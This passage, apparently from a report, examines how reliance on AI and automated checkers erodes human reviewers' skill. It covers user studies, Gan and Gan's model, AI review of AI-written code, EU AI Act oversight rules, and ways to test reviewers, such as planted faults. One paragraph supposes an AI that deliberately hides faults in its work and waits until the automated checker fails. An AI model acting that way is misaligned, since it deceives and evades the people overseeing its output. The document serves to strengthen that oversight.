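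Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring skill than METR, which measured speed. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, they asked students and staff at a German university to solve four mathematical problems, with ChatGPT if they wished. About 95 percent answered the easiest problem correctly, but only 48 percent answered the hardest correctly. On the hardest, the share who believed they were right exceeded the share who were by almost 35 percentage points. However, their confidence that they could prove their answers correct was about 14 points lower than their confidence in the answers themselves, so many seem to have sensed that they were accepting something they could not check.

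Hümmer and colleagues surveyed people three times over six months, but only 21 to 36 took part each time, and not always the same people. Only those who used ChatGPT had to say whether they thought their answer was right, so the figures for belief and accuracy may cover slightly different groups. Everyone could use ChatGPT, so there was no comparison group to show how well people would have done without it.

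This overconfidence may arise partly because people mistake the machine's knowledge for their own. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) cites several studies in which relying on outside systems made people think they knew more than they did.

### Noticing only when something goes wrong

For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues asked 12 regular AI users about times they had accepted its work without checking it carefully. Some had done so on purpose, because the task didn't matter much or they were short of time. One said the problem was less awareness than discipline. Others had not realized at the time that they were doing it. One discovered that an AI had cited an article that did not exist, and said this "snapped me out of it".

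Another interviewee said her coding skills were getting rusty because AI now wrote all her code. So some people do notice that they are losing a skill, at least in general terms. But noticing may not change much. A third interviewee called the loss a trade-off, since people who avoided AI would fall behind those who used it. This is the ignored-warnings explanation on a small scale, with the same person noticing the loss and deciding to accept it.

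Dissanayake and colleagues then ran an experiment that resembles a buyer's review. They asked 36 people to complete short Python programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted fault that the automatic checks did not catch. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

Participants worked on 71 tasks with a hidden fault and fixed the fault in 28 of them (39 percent). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. On average, they were almost as confident when they failed as when they succeeded.

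Participants did more than run the automatic checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, so laziness does not explain most of the failures. But often they only reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work. In 35 tasks they produced a result that exposed the fault. In five of those they looked at the result and did not see what it meant, as expected if they had lost the skill.

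Beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, but the less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident. This resembles Kruger and Dunning's finding, though the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

Feedback helped people check their work but barely lowered their confidence. Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how well their first three solutions had performed. The share of hidden faults they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 percent, while their average confidence on those tasks fell from 4.17 to 4.09. Practice may account for some of the improvement.

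A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the faulty task came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive. If it holds up, a buyer that tightens its reviews after an accident may relax them after very few good deliveries.

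Participants had some sense of when they had been careless. They rated their checking as more thorough on the tasks where they caught the fault, and they spent almost twice as long on those tasks. So asking reviewers whether they checked more or less carefully than usual may be more useful than asking how confident they are.

### Skill and awareness in the same people

Even taken together, these results do not show that AI erodes people's skills without their knowing it. The doctors whose unaided results fell and the programmers who were overconfident were different groups, and a programmer who confidently misses a fault may never have had the skill to find it.

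| Study | Did it follow unaided skill over time? | Did it compare beliefs with results? |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Yes, over six months | No |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Yes, over one to two years | No |
| Rinta-Kahila and colleagues | Only through people's memories | Only through people's memories |
| METR's 2025 trial | No | Yes, for speed |
| Hümmer and colleagues | No, since people could use ChatGPT | Yes, in a changing group |
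| Dissanayake and colleagues | No | Yes, within one session |

None of these studies measured both people's skill and their own estimate of it over time. Researchers could do this fairly cheaply in a study like the Norwegian one by asking each doctor, before each phase without AI, how often she expected to find a polyp, and comparing her answer with her results. If her results fell from 28 to 22 percent while her estimate stayed at 28, she would have lost skill, or at least effort, without noticing. If her estimate fell too, she would have noticed, and researchers could then ask whether she told anyone. Each doctor would need to do several hundred colonoscopies per phase to distinguish a drop that size from chance.

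There is some evidence that people can learn to keep track of how much they practice their own skills. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment in which people received feedback on how they had recently used an AI assistant and what that meant for their practice. They handed less of their thinking to the assistant, and the feedback helped them judge whether they were still getting enough practice. At AccComp, a monthly count of the reports each accountant had worked through by hand would have shown zero for years.

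## How better automated checks can leave weaker human checkers

Even with such a count, AccComp's managers might have accepted a count of zero because the software was so reliable. Gan and Gan (2026) model this kind of decision mathematically in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. In their model, an organization can foresee exactly how much skill its staff will lose and still choose to let them lose most of it.

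### What an extra unit of skill is worth

The organization has people and an automated checker looking for the same kind of fault. Each supplies separate evidence about whether a piece of work is faulty, and the model adds the evidence together. In the units of Gan and Gan's worked example,

detection rate = Φ(√(B + K + G) − 1.645)

K is the staff's skill, G is the evidence from the checker, and B, which equals 0.25, is what people could tell without specialist training. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, so more evidence of any kind raises the detection rate. The 1.645 keeps the false alarm rate, the share of sound work that reviewers reject, at 5 percent. Without a limit on false alarms, reviewers could catch every fault by rejecting everything.

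Suppose an organization whose staff have no specialist skill pays for one unit of it. Without a working checker, the detection rate rises from 13 to 30 percent. With the weakest checker in the example (G = 2.25), it rises from 47 to 59 percent. With the best (G = 16), it rises only from 99.1 to 99.4 percent, because the checker already catches nearly everything.

Gan and Gan's result depends on this pattern. If m is the chance of missing a fault while the checker works, their condition is

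∂²m / ∂K∂G > 0

More skill lowers m, so the slope of m with respect to K is negative. Under the condition, a better checker moves this slope closer to zero, which means that an extra unit of skill prevents fewer misses while the checker works. Skill costs as much as before, so the last unit is now worth less than it costs, and the organization keeps less skill.

The condition does not always hold. In the model, it holds if reviewers may reject more than about 2.3 percent of sound work, or if the checker would catch at least half of the faults without help from trained staff. With a stricter limit and a weak checker, staff skill and the checker can make each other more useful. Some real tools may work this way. For example, if a scanner marks suspicious spots that only a specialist can interpret, a better scanner is a reason to train more specialists.

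The result also holds only if skilled people add something while the checker is working. If they mattered only as a backup, a more accurate checker would not by itself make their skill less valuable.

### The best checker with the weakest backup

Gan and Gan compare three organizations that differ only in how good their automated checker is. Each organization loses 15 percent of its skill per period and decides how much to replace, either by paying for training or by having staff do some routine work by hand. The checker fails after working for a long time.

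| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection rate while it works | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organization with the best automated checker pays for a little training but gives its staff no routine practice. When the checker fails, the staff miss 78.5 percent of faults, not much better than the 87.4 percent that untrained people would miss. Failures in the example tend to last, so the organization starts rebuilding its skill at once and has nearly caught up with the others after ten periods.

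This organization makes its choice knowing that the checker will be down a fifth of the time and how fast skill fades, and it bears the full consequences of every fault it misses. Over a long period it misses 8.8 percent of faults, compared with 15.0 percent for the organization with the weakest checker. It misses more during failures (41.3 percent against 23.0 percent), but more than makes up for this the rest of the time.

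So a buyer can have weak reviewers without having failed to notice anything. This is a precise form of the do-without view, and none of the three explanations is needed.

But real buyers often bear only part of the harm. When the Phoenix payroll system failed, much of the harm fell on employees who were paid wrongly. In Gan and Gan's example, an organization that uses the middle checker and bears only 30 percent of the harm keeps so little skill that it catches 23 percent of faults, rather than 50 percent, when the checker fails.

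A low average can also be the wrong goal. A regulator might want reviewers to catch at least half of the faults even when the automated checker is down. Reviewers at the organizations with the weakest and middle checkers already do, but the organization with the best checker would have to spend about 15 percent more to meet that standard.

Gan and Gan chose the numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from data. They prove the direction of the effect in a simpler two-period version of the model, but the size of the drop depends on their assumptions about costs and failures. Polish doctors' unaided results fell after their clinics introduced AI. This is consistent with the model, but it does not show that anyone cut back on practice because the AI was good.

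### Why a promise to retrain is not enough

The recovery in the table is fast because new training takes effect in the next period, but many skills take longer to build. Suppose an organization needs a skill level of 1 to meet its target, loses 10 percent of its skill each period, and gets no benefit from new training until four periods after the checker fails. It has to make four decisions with the skill it already has, one when the checker fails and one in each of the next three periods.

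If it starts at exactly 1, its skill falls to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729, so it misses the target at every decision after the first. To have 1 left at the fourth decision, after three losses, it must start with

1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372

That shrinks to 1.235, then 1.111, then 1. The power is three, not four, because the first decision comes before any skill is lost. A longer delay requires a much larger reserve. If training took 12 periods to help, the organization would need to start with 1 ÷ 0.9¹¹, or about 3.19.

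An organization can manage with less skill if trainees or experienced hires are already due to arrive, or if staff regain skill by checking work by hand while the automated checker is down. It can also delay accepting work until the checker is running again, or apply a stricter standard. In the example, letting false alarms rise from 5 to 20 percent raises the detection rate of the organization with the best checker from 21.5 to 50.6 percent at the start of a failure, without any extra skill. A buyer of office software could probably tolerate the delays, but a hospital often could not.

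### When the organization does not foresee the loss

Unlike the managers in the model, AccComp's managers did not know how much their accountants had come to depend on the software. An organization that has never measured its unaided detection rate can easily make the same mistake, because it can learn very little about that rate from its results with the checker.

Suppose the organization with the best checker wrongly believes that its staff are as skilled as the staff at the organization with the weakest checker. It would expect to catch 99.9 percent of faults with the checker and 75 percent without it, but the true figures are 99.3 and 21.5 percent. While the checker works, the organization misses about seven faults in every 1,000 instead of the one or two it expects, and managers may not learn of those faults for years. Until the checker fails, they have almost no chance of discovering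 that their staff alone would catch far fewer faults than expected.

Because it trusts its reviewers, this organization has little reason to arrange a backup checker or plan to postpone decisions. It may also start retraining late. The organizations in the model know at once when the checker fails, but a real checker can fail silently, for example when the work shifts to something it doesn't cover. If nobody notices, training stays at its old low level and the detection rate stays at about 21.5 percent. The rate could be lower if reviewers keep trusting the checker.

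Capability masking, a term from Rohde's *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026), might explain why managers make this mistake. They see convincing AI output and conclude that the AI has replaced the human skill behind such work, when they still depend on people to verify the output. This resembles the paperwork explanation, with AI output in place of the reassuring documents.

Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, describes a loss that an organization could miss even if it tested its own staff. Firms hire experts from a shared pool, and each saves money by cutting the junior jobs in which people become experts. The existing experts still check the AI's work competently, so everything looks stable. In Gan and Gan's terms, every firm is counting on the same pool of experienced hires to rebuild its skill.

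Both papers are conceptual, and Lovett offers the depletion of whole professions as a prediction, not as something anyone has observed.

If an organization had estimated its unaided detection rate before it cut back on practice, that would be good evidence that it chose its low level of skill. General awareness of the danger would be weaker evidence. Gan and Gan recount that in 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automation does not reinforce that skill. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

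### The case for letting AI check AI

A supporter of the do-without view could accept all of this and propose a second AI as the backup. This works well in the model. If the organization with the best checker kept the middle one in reserve, it would catch about 82 percent of faults when the first failed, even with no trained staff, compared with 75 percent for the organization whose people practice all the time. Gan and Gan agree that a good enough second checker can reduce the human skill an organization needs to zero. An AI checker also doesn't lose skill when nobody uses it, and it can read far more work than people can.

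*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to its code. The average developer made 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, fell slightly.

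This is evidence for letting AI check AI, and it makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely. But developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem with it. A low count of reverts could therefore mean good work or poor checking, as could a low count of faults found by a buyer's reviewers. He and colleagues also caution that reverts do not capture all defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain.

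The researchers estimated that, at the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, developers made 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They could not tell whether the developers were clearing up old faults or repairing new ones. However, in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

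People also commented less often when they did review. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. The AI may have already raised the important points, but a reviewer who approves without comment probably gets less practice in finding faults. The study did not test whether the reviewers could still find them.

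Other software projects show similar signs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations. People there kept reviewing about 80 percent of the changes that showed no trace of AI, but they wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examines, nobody else reviewed or commented on 79 percent of the merged changes that people made with AI.

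### When both AI checkers miss the same faults

A second AI checker is a good backup only if it does not fail for the same reasons as the first. Suppose two checkers each miss 100 of 1,000 faults. If they miss them independently, only about 10 faults get past both. But if 50 of the faults lie in a shared blind spot, perhaps because both checkers rely on the same incorrect reference material, and their other misses are independent, about 53 get past both. A person who caught half of those would stop about 26 faults, more than the 10 that would get past both checkers if all their misses were independent.

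People can share the AI's blind spot, particularly if they work from the same reference material. Buyers therefore have reason to use checkers that fail in different ways, and a separately built AI might sometimes be better than a person who has learned to defer to the first AI.

Someone also has to establish that the checkers are good and that they make different mistakes. An organization that buys an AI checker again has to decide what to buy and whether it works. Lovett argues that people can properly validate an AI's output only if they have deep knowledge of the field, which they may no longer acquire once AI does the work. But choosing and testing a checker takes far fewer experts than reading every change. This probably means that AI can replace many human checkers, but that a buyer should keep a small group skilled enough to judge the AI.

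Average results are even less reassuring if the AI that produces the work might hide faults on purpose. The organization with the best automated checker misses 8.8 percent of faults on average, but an AI that could choose when to hide faults would wait until the checker failed, when people miss 78.5 percent. Requiring a minimum detection rate at all times limits what the AI can gain from timing, but it does not protect against a kind of fault that nobody thought to look for.

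### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act relies on people to oversee what it calls high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. The organizations that use the systems are much like buyers. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

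These rules were due to take effect on August 2, 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

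The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it softened Article 4, on AI literacy. Organizations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

As Gan and Gan point out, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 specifies how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they could do the work without it. An organization could appoint experienced reviewers and give them no practice for years. It would presumably break the rule once they were no longer competent, but neither article provides a way for it to find out.

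Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that overseers can correct an AI's errors only if they can identify them, and that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reports in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that teams often point to an organizational chart as proof that they have competent overseers. Such a chart shows who has the job but doesn't show how many faults they would catch.

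Technical standards may eventually supply some of the detail. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) records that only one of the planned standards, on quality management, had appeared by then.

US rules for nuclear reactor operators are much more specific. Gan and Gan note that an operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months to keep an active license, and must pass an operating test every year. An operator who works too few shifts must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the job.

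## How an organization can test whether it can still oversee

Neither NASA nor the RAF had measured what share of faults its remaining staff would miss. Some organizations measure this, or at least try to stop it from getting worse. Airports test their security staff with fake weapons, regulators require nuclear operators and pilots to practice, and British nuclear sites must justify staff cuts in advance. An outside reviewer may also notice a loss that insiders have missed.

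### Planting faults among the deliveries

In the earlier example, reviewers found 4 faulty deliveries out of 100, and the manager could not tell whether the contractor had improved or her reviewers had got worse. She can find out by having someone plant 10 known faults among the deliveries without telling the reviewers. If they find 2 of the 10, their detection rate is about 20 percent, and the 4 real faults they found imply about 20 in total (4 ÷ 0.2).

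These estimates are very rough. With only 10 planted faults, the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of detection rates reasonably consistent with the result, runs from about 3 to 56 percent. The 4 real faults found would imply about 7 in total at a detection rate of 56 percent, but more than 100 at 3 percent, so every delivery could be faulty. If the reviewers had found 20 of 100 planted faults, the interval would shrink to between 13 and 29 percent, implying roughly 14 to 32 real faults.

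Even so, the small test is enough to answer the manager's question. Reviewers who still caught 80 percent of faults would find 2 or fewer out of 10 in fewer than one in 10,000 such tests, so her reviewers have almost certainly got worse. A milder loss is much harder to detect, because reviewers whose detection rate had fallen only to 60 percent would still find at least 8 of the 10 faults about one time in six.

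Faults planted to test reviewers have to be about as hard to find as the real ones. Suppose reviewers find 20 percent of the planted faults and four real ones. That suggests there are about 20 real faults, but if the reviewers catch only 10 percent of real faults, there are about 40. The reviewers and their managers should not choose the planted faults, because they want a good score. Someone must also keep a list of the planted faults and remove them all afterward. For a document like a reactor's safety case, it is safer to plant them in a copy.

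The same test can show whether warnings reach the official who accepts or rejects the work. If reviewers find 8 of the 10 planted faults but the official hears about only 2, the buyer still has the skill but is losing warnings between the reviewers and the official. NASA could have used such a test to find this problem before an accident revealed it.

### Fake weapons and fake applicants

Many airports plant faults using threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects something, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fake. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed almost 1.2 million of these events, involving 728 screeners at one European airport over four years.

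The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners caught 79 percent of the items in about 1,200 tests. Screeners who were better at finding the fake images also did better in the covert tests, so planted faults can predict how well people find real ones. But screeners caught a larger share of the fake images than of the real items. Some of the fakes may have been too easy, since screeners in an earlier study said that about a third of such images looked unrealistic.

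Scores on the fake images rose during the four years, until the average screener was catching more than 90 percent. The airport was replacing as few as 10 percent of the images a year, so Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had come to recognize the images. The high scores also made it harder to tell good screeners from weak ones. At the start, a screener had to see 93 fake images in six months to get a score reliable enough for comparing groups. By the end, she had to see 189, or 324 for a score reliable enough to decide whether to send her for retraining. More than 80 percent of screeners had seen fewer than that.

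A buyer's engineers might review only 20 major pieces of work a year, which is too few to score each engineer this way. The buyer could instead combine the whole team's results over several years.

Test results also depend heavily on how hard the faults are to find. In the covert tests, the odds of catching an item in the hardest category were about one-eighth of the odds in the easiest. A buyer that wants a reassuring result can get one by planting obvious faults. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) explains in *Covert Testing* that its testers devise harder tests once officers start to catch the existing ones. This keeps officers alert, but it means a lower score one year may reflect a harder test. To track a gradual loss, a buyer needs new faults of about the same difficulty each time.

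Covert tests can reveal that screeners miss most of what they should catch. In 2006, screeners at Los Angeles International Airport missed fake bomb materials in 75 percent of 70 tests, and screeners at Chicago O'Hare missed them in 60 percent of 75, according to Police Magazine (2007). But the tests also need checking. In 2019, GAO recommended that the TSA improve the quality of its airport test results, and the TSA agreed.

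GAO has also tested HealthCare.gov by applying for coverage under invented identities. The marketplace approved all four fictitious applicants for late 2024, and 18 of 20 others had subsidized coverage as of September 2025, according to Axios' *Obamacare exchanges vulnerable to fraud* (2025). This is good evidence that the marketplace's checks rarely stop such applications. The tests don't measure how many real applicants commit fraud, and GAO cautioned that the results do not generalize to the people enrolled.

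GAO had obtained similar results between 2014 and 2016, so the checks were probably always weak. A buyer that tests its reviewers only once cannot tell from a low score whether they were ever better.

Planting faults can improve people's work as well as measure it. People are more likely to miss things that seldom appear, and fake weapons give screeners more to find. However, Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only see fake threats may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no fake threat.

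### Separating skill from willingness to reject

A detection rate can mislead when nobody counts false alarms. The airport study had this weakness, since the system did not record false alarms separately from bags that screeners stopped for other reasons, such as too much liquid. Signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study how people tell two things apart, combines both rates in one measure:

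d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the detection rate. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(5%) is about −1.64. Someone who guesses rejects sound and faulty work equally often, which gives a d′ of 0.

The table applies this to the reviewers in the example:

| Reviewers | Faulty work rejected | Sound work rejected | d′ |
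|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cuts | 80% | 5% | 2.5 |
| Less skilled | 20% | 5% | 0.8 |
| As skilled as before, but reluctant to reject | 20% | 0.04% | 2.5 |
| Less skilled, but quick to reject | 80% | 52% | 0.8 |

Reviewers who have lost skill and reviewers who have become reluctant to reject work would both find 4 of the 20 real faults. The buyer can tell them apart by including sound work in the test, because the less skilled reviewers would reject about 5 of 100 sound deliveries and the reluctant ones would probably reject none. Managers at the Kennedy Space Center discouraged inspectors from formally rejecting work, so an inspector there might have had a low hit rate despite excellent skill.

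Reviewers may be more willing to reject work in a test, where doing so does not delay a project or annoy a manager. So it is worth testing them both in a separate exercise and with faults planted in their everyday work. If they do well in the exercise but badly at work, the likely cause is a lack of time or will.

Gan and Gan describe how to run such a test. The organization first decides which kind of error reviewers must catch, how quickly, and what information they would still have without their usual help. It then gives the reviewers new cases for which independent judges have already settled the right answers. The cases should resemble the ones reviewers would face if the checker failed, and those may be unfamiliar.

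The same people take the test with and without the checker. In Gan and Gan's example, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, reviewers catch 50.0 percent of errors unaided and 91.1 percent with the checker. These figures give a d′ of 1.645 and 2.993. In the model, independent sources of evidence add up when d′ is squared, so the checker contributes

2.993² − 1.645² = 8.96 − 2.71 = 6.25

The organization then scores the checker alone on the same cases. If the square of its d′ is well above 6.25, the reviewers are not getting its full benefit. They may be deferring to it instead of using their own judgment, or it may be catching mostly the errors they would catch anyway. If the checker's score falls when the organization repeats the test on current work, the checker has started to fail without anyone noticing.

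A buyer could use the same method to see how much its engineers depend on a contractor, by giving them some analyses with the contractor's briefing and others without it. If the engineers find faults only when the contractor's staff have explained where the difficulties are, they will probably miss any fault that the contractor has missed or would rather not mention.

These tests need many cases. With 100 faulty and 100 sound ones, the standard error of d′ in the example is about 0.25. That is precise enough to tell reviewers who catch half of the errors from reviewers who catch 90 percent, but not to detect a 15 percent loss of skill in a single period. Adding sound cases is an easy way to improve the test, and 400 of them would cut the standard error to 0.16. All of this is a proposal that Gan and Gan have not yet tried on a real organization.

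### Practice rules for operators and pilots

Regulators can also require practice, which is easier to measure than skill. Gan and Gan note that US nuclear reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts and, every year, practice responding to certain abnormal events, on a simulator if necessary. An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days in the type of aircraft they are going to fly.

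Some evidence suggests that recent practice matters more than long experience. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying was a better predictor of skill at flying an approach by hand than total flight experience was. If the same is true of engineers, a buyer should not assume that a veteran engineer who has spent ten years managing contracts can still check a stress calculation.

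But a practice rule guarantees people only a chance to keep their skill, and sometimes a small one. Three required takeoffs involve little hand flying, because pilots can generally switch on the autopilot at 500 feet. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) explains why the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could not tell whether airlines had followed its advice to let pilots fly by hand more often.

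FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation for 90 percent of flying time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. Auditors visited nine airlines and found that only two had analyzed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two of the nine discouraged pilots from flying by hand in normal conditions.

The official tests did not fill this gap, because they allowed pilots to use some automation. A pilot who evaluated others on the FAA's behalf told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during an evaluation, to avoid making mistakes. The test then measures how well they fly with the autopilot on.

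The auditors also described a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots. About 80 percent said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. When they flew with only basic instruments, their average scores on different maneuvers ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, below the FAA's standard of 4. The auditors took this as a sign that pilots may overestimate their manual skill. The study is better evidence than most because the same pilots reported their habits and took the test. But nobody had tested them years earlier, so it does not show how much skill they had lost.

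Predictable tests may also make people look more skilled than they are. According to the auditors, a 2013 NASA study found that what pilots learn from rehearsed emergencies may not carry over well to unexpected ones. Reviewers likewise have an easier task if they know that the planted faults always arrive in March.

The FAA agreed to write guidance on how pilots should monitor automated systems but refused to base training on metrics. It also pointed to a new training rule, binding from 2019, that would require pilots to fly some arrivals and departures by hand and be tested on it. The auditors left both their recommendations open, partly because the FAA had not explained how it knew the additional training would be enough.

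Gan and Gan suggest that organizations combine a minimum amount of unaided checking with a regular unaided test, and supervise anyone returning after too little practice. A buyer might have each engineer work through one of the contractor's calculations every quarter before looking at the contractor's answer. Only the tests can show the buyer how much unaided checking is needed to keep the detection rate high enough.

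### Staffing baselines at British nuclear sites

A buyer can also try to prevent the loss by examining each staff cut before making it. British nuclear licensees must do this under Licence Condition 36. ONR's *LC 36* explains that a licensee must keep enough money and staff to operate the site safely, and must control any change to its organization or resources that might affect safety. It must classify each proposed change by its importance for safety and document why the change is safe. ONR can order a licensee to halt a change, which can then resume only with ONR's consent. General Cowan set the Ministry of Defence's 20 percent savings target without any overall assessment of the risks, which a nuclear licensee could not lawfully do.

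Licensees assess these changes against a nuclear baseline. ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025) describes it as a record of all the roles that could affect nuclear safety, including those of people who act as intelligent customer for contractors' work. For each role, the licensee states and justifies how many competent people it needs, and compares this with how many it has. It must allow for leave, training and sickness. If the work requires 10 people at all times and each is available 75 percent of the time, the licensee needs 14.

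A licensee should be able to show that the person named for each role can realistically do the job to the required standard. ONR does not accept a list of names alone as sufficient. The licensee should also identify the roles that contractors hold, so that it knows where it would be vulnerable if they left.

The guidance also warns against "salami slicing", in which a licensee makes a large change through a series of small ones. The Bell Report raised the same worry about contracting out. A baseline helps because the licensee can compare the tenth small cut with the original requirement as well as with the previous year's staffing. But ONR expects licensees to keep the baseline up to date. If a licensee lowers the requirement a little after each cut, the baseline will drift like a highway agency's cost estimates.

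The main weakness of a baseline is that it records people and their qualifications, not the share of faults they find. ONR says that current staffing is not evidence that staffing is adequate, but it allows a well-established site to rely on a good operating and safety record. The Shuttle's record before Columbia shows how little such a record can prove. ONR's inspectors also look for signs of trouble, such as persistent staff shortages, people who have long held a post without being fully qualified for it, and maintenance delays. A test with planted faults would be more direct evidence than any of these.

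### Outside reviewers and the inspectors general

Baselines and practice records come from the organization itself, so someone outside has to check them. In 1998 British regulators audited Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, but only after a digger accidentally cut a power cable and left part of the site without power for 16 hours. They found that the operator, the UK Atomic Energy Authority, depended too much on contractors. They also suspected that it had been running plants "without clear knowledge of some of the risks", according to The Irish Times' *`Chronic problems' at nuclear plant*. Outsiders are best placed to find this kind of loss, because an operator can hardly report a risk it does not know about.

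Outside reviewers also make mistakes. The panel that approved NASA's Shuttle contract in 1996 did so too early to see its effects. Reviewers seldom have much time, and they may rely on documents and interviews the organization has chosen. They usually learn more if they recheck a sample of the work its staff have accepted.

In the US government, inspectors general do much of this work by auditing and investigating their own agencies. Their offices produced the detailed accounts of HealthCare.gov's launch and of pilots' manual flying. By May 31, 2026, the average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department had 19 percent fewer staff than in December 2024, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026). The Treasury's office had lost 31 percent of its staff and the Education Department's 28 percent. President Trump had also fired 11 of the 13 Cabinet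 inspectors general.

The offices are also publishing less. In the first half of fiscal year 2026, they issued on average 15 percent fewer audit reports and 25 percent fewer investigative reports than in a typical half-year between 2020 and 2024. The Education Department's office issued 66 percent fewer audits. Staff cuts may not explain the whole decline, because a 43-day government shutdown fell within that half-year. But investigative reports fell most at the three offices that lost the largest share of their staff, by 54 to 59 percent.

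These figures count reports without measuring their quality, and a smaller office might still find the most serious problems. But a department may look better run when its inspector general publishes fewer findings, just as a contractor seems to improve when the buyer's reviewers miss more faults.

Auditors with the skill to find a fault may still have a reason not to report it if their independence is under pressure. In NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'*, 11 current and former staff members said that some inspectors general had promoted the president and his appointees in ways that violated their offices' legal independence. Lerner's (2026) commentary, *The identity crisis threatening federal watchdogs*, describes inspectors general as caught between that independence and the priorities of the executive branch.

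Inspectors general need oversight too. A committee of their own council handles complaints against them, and GAO found that the committee did not always follow its rules. Between fiscal year 2021 and the first half of fiscal year 2025, the committee received 16,245 complaints, opened 460 cases and completed 15 investigation reports, and it reviewed many of the cases late. Most of that period came before the staff cuts, so the problem predates them. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the administration also put a hold on the council's funding in 2025.

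### Who is competent to write the test

If noticing the loss of a skill requires that skill, writing a test for it may too. A buyer with no good engineers might plant faults so obvious that anyone could find them, and wrongly conclude that it can still oversee the work. It could hire an expert to write the test, but it would have to judge whether the expert was any good, and hiring a second expert to do that would raise the same problem.

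The difficulty is smaller than it sounds, because the person who writes a test puts the faults in and so does not have to find them. Medical laboratories take proficiency tests that work this way. An outside body prepares the samples it sends them, so it knows what the samples contain and can mark the answers even if it is no better at analyzing samples than the laboratory's staff.

Buyers can also use real faults whose consequences are now known. The testers of Queensland's health payroll recorded its defects, and accident reports describe the flaws in the Nimrod and the Shuttle in detail. A buyer could give its reviewers the documents that existed before another organization's failure and see whether they find the cause. It would need to disguise famous cases and include some sound work to measure false alarms.

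A manager without technical knowledge can judge both the difficulty of a test and the reviewers' performance by giving the same test to other people. Gan and Gan recommend testing people who lack the specialist training, to learn how much anyone could find without it. Suppose a test contains 20 planted faults. Engineers from another organization find 16, the buyer's own reviewers find 5, and its contract managers, who have no engineering training, find 4. The reviewers are then hardly better than untrained staff. If all three groups find 18, the test is too easy, but if they all find 2, either it is too hard or some of the planted faults are not faults.

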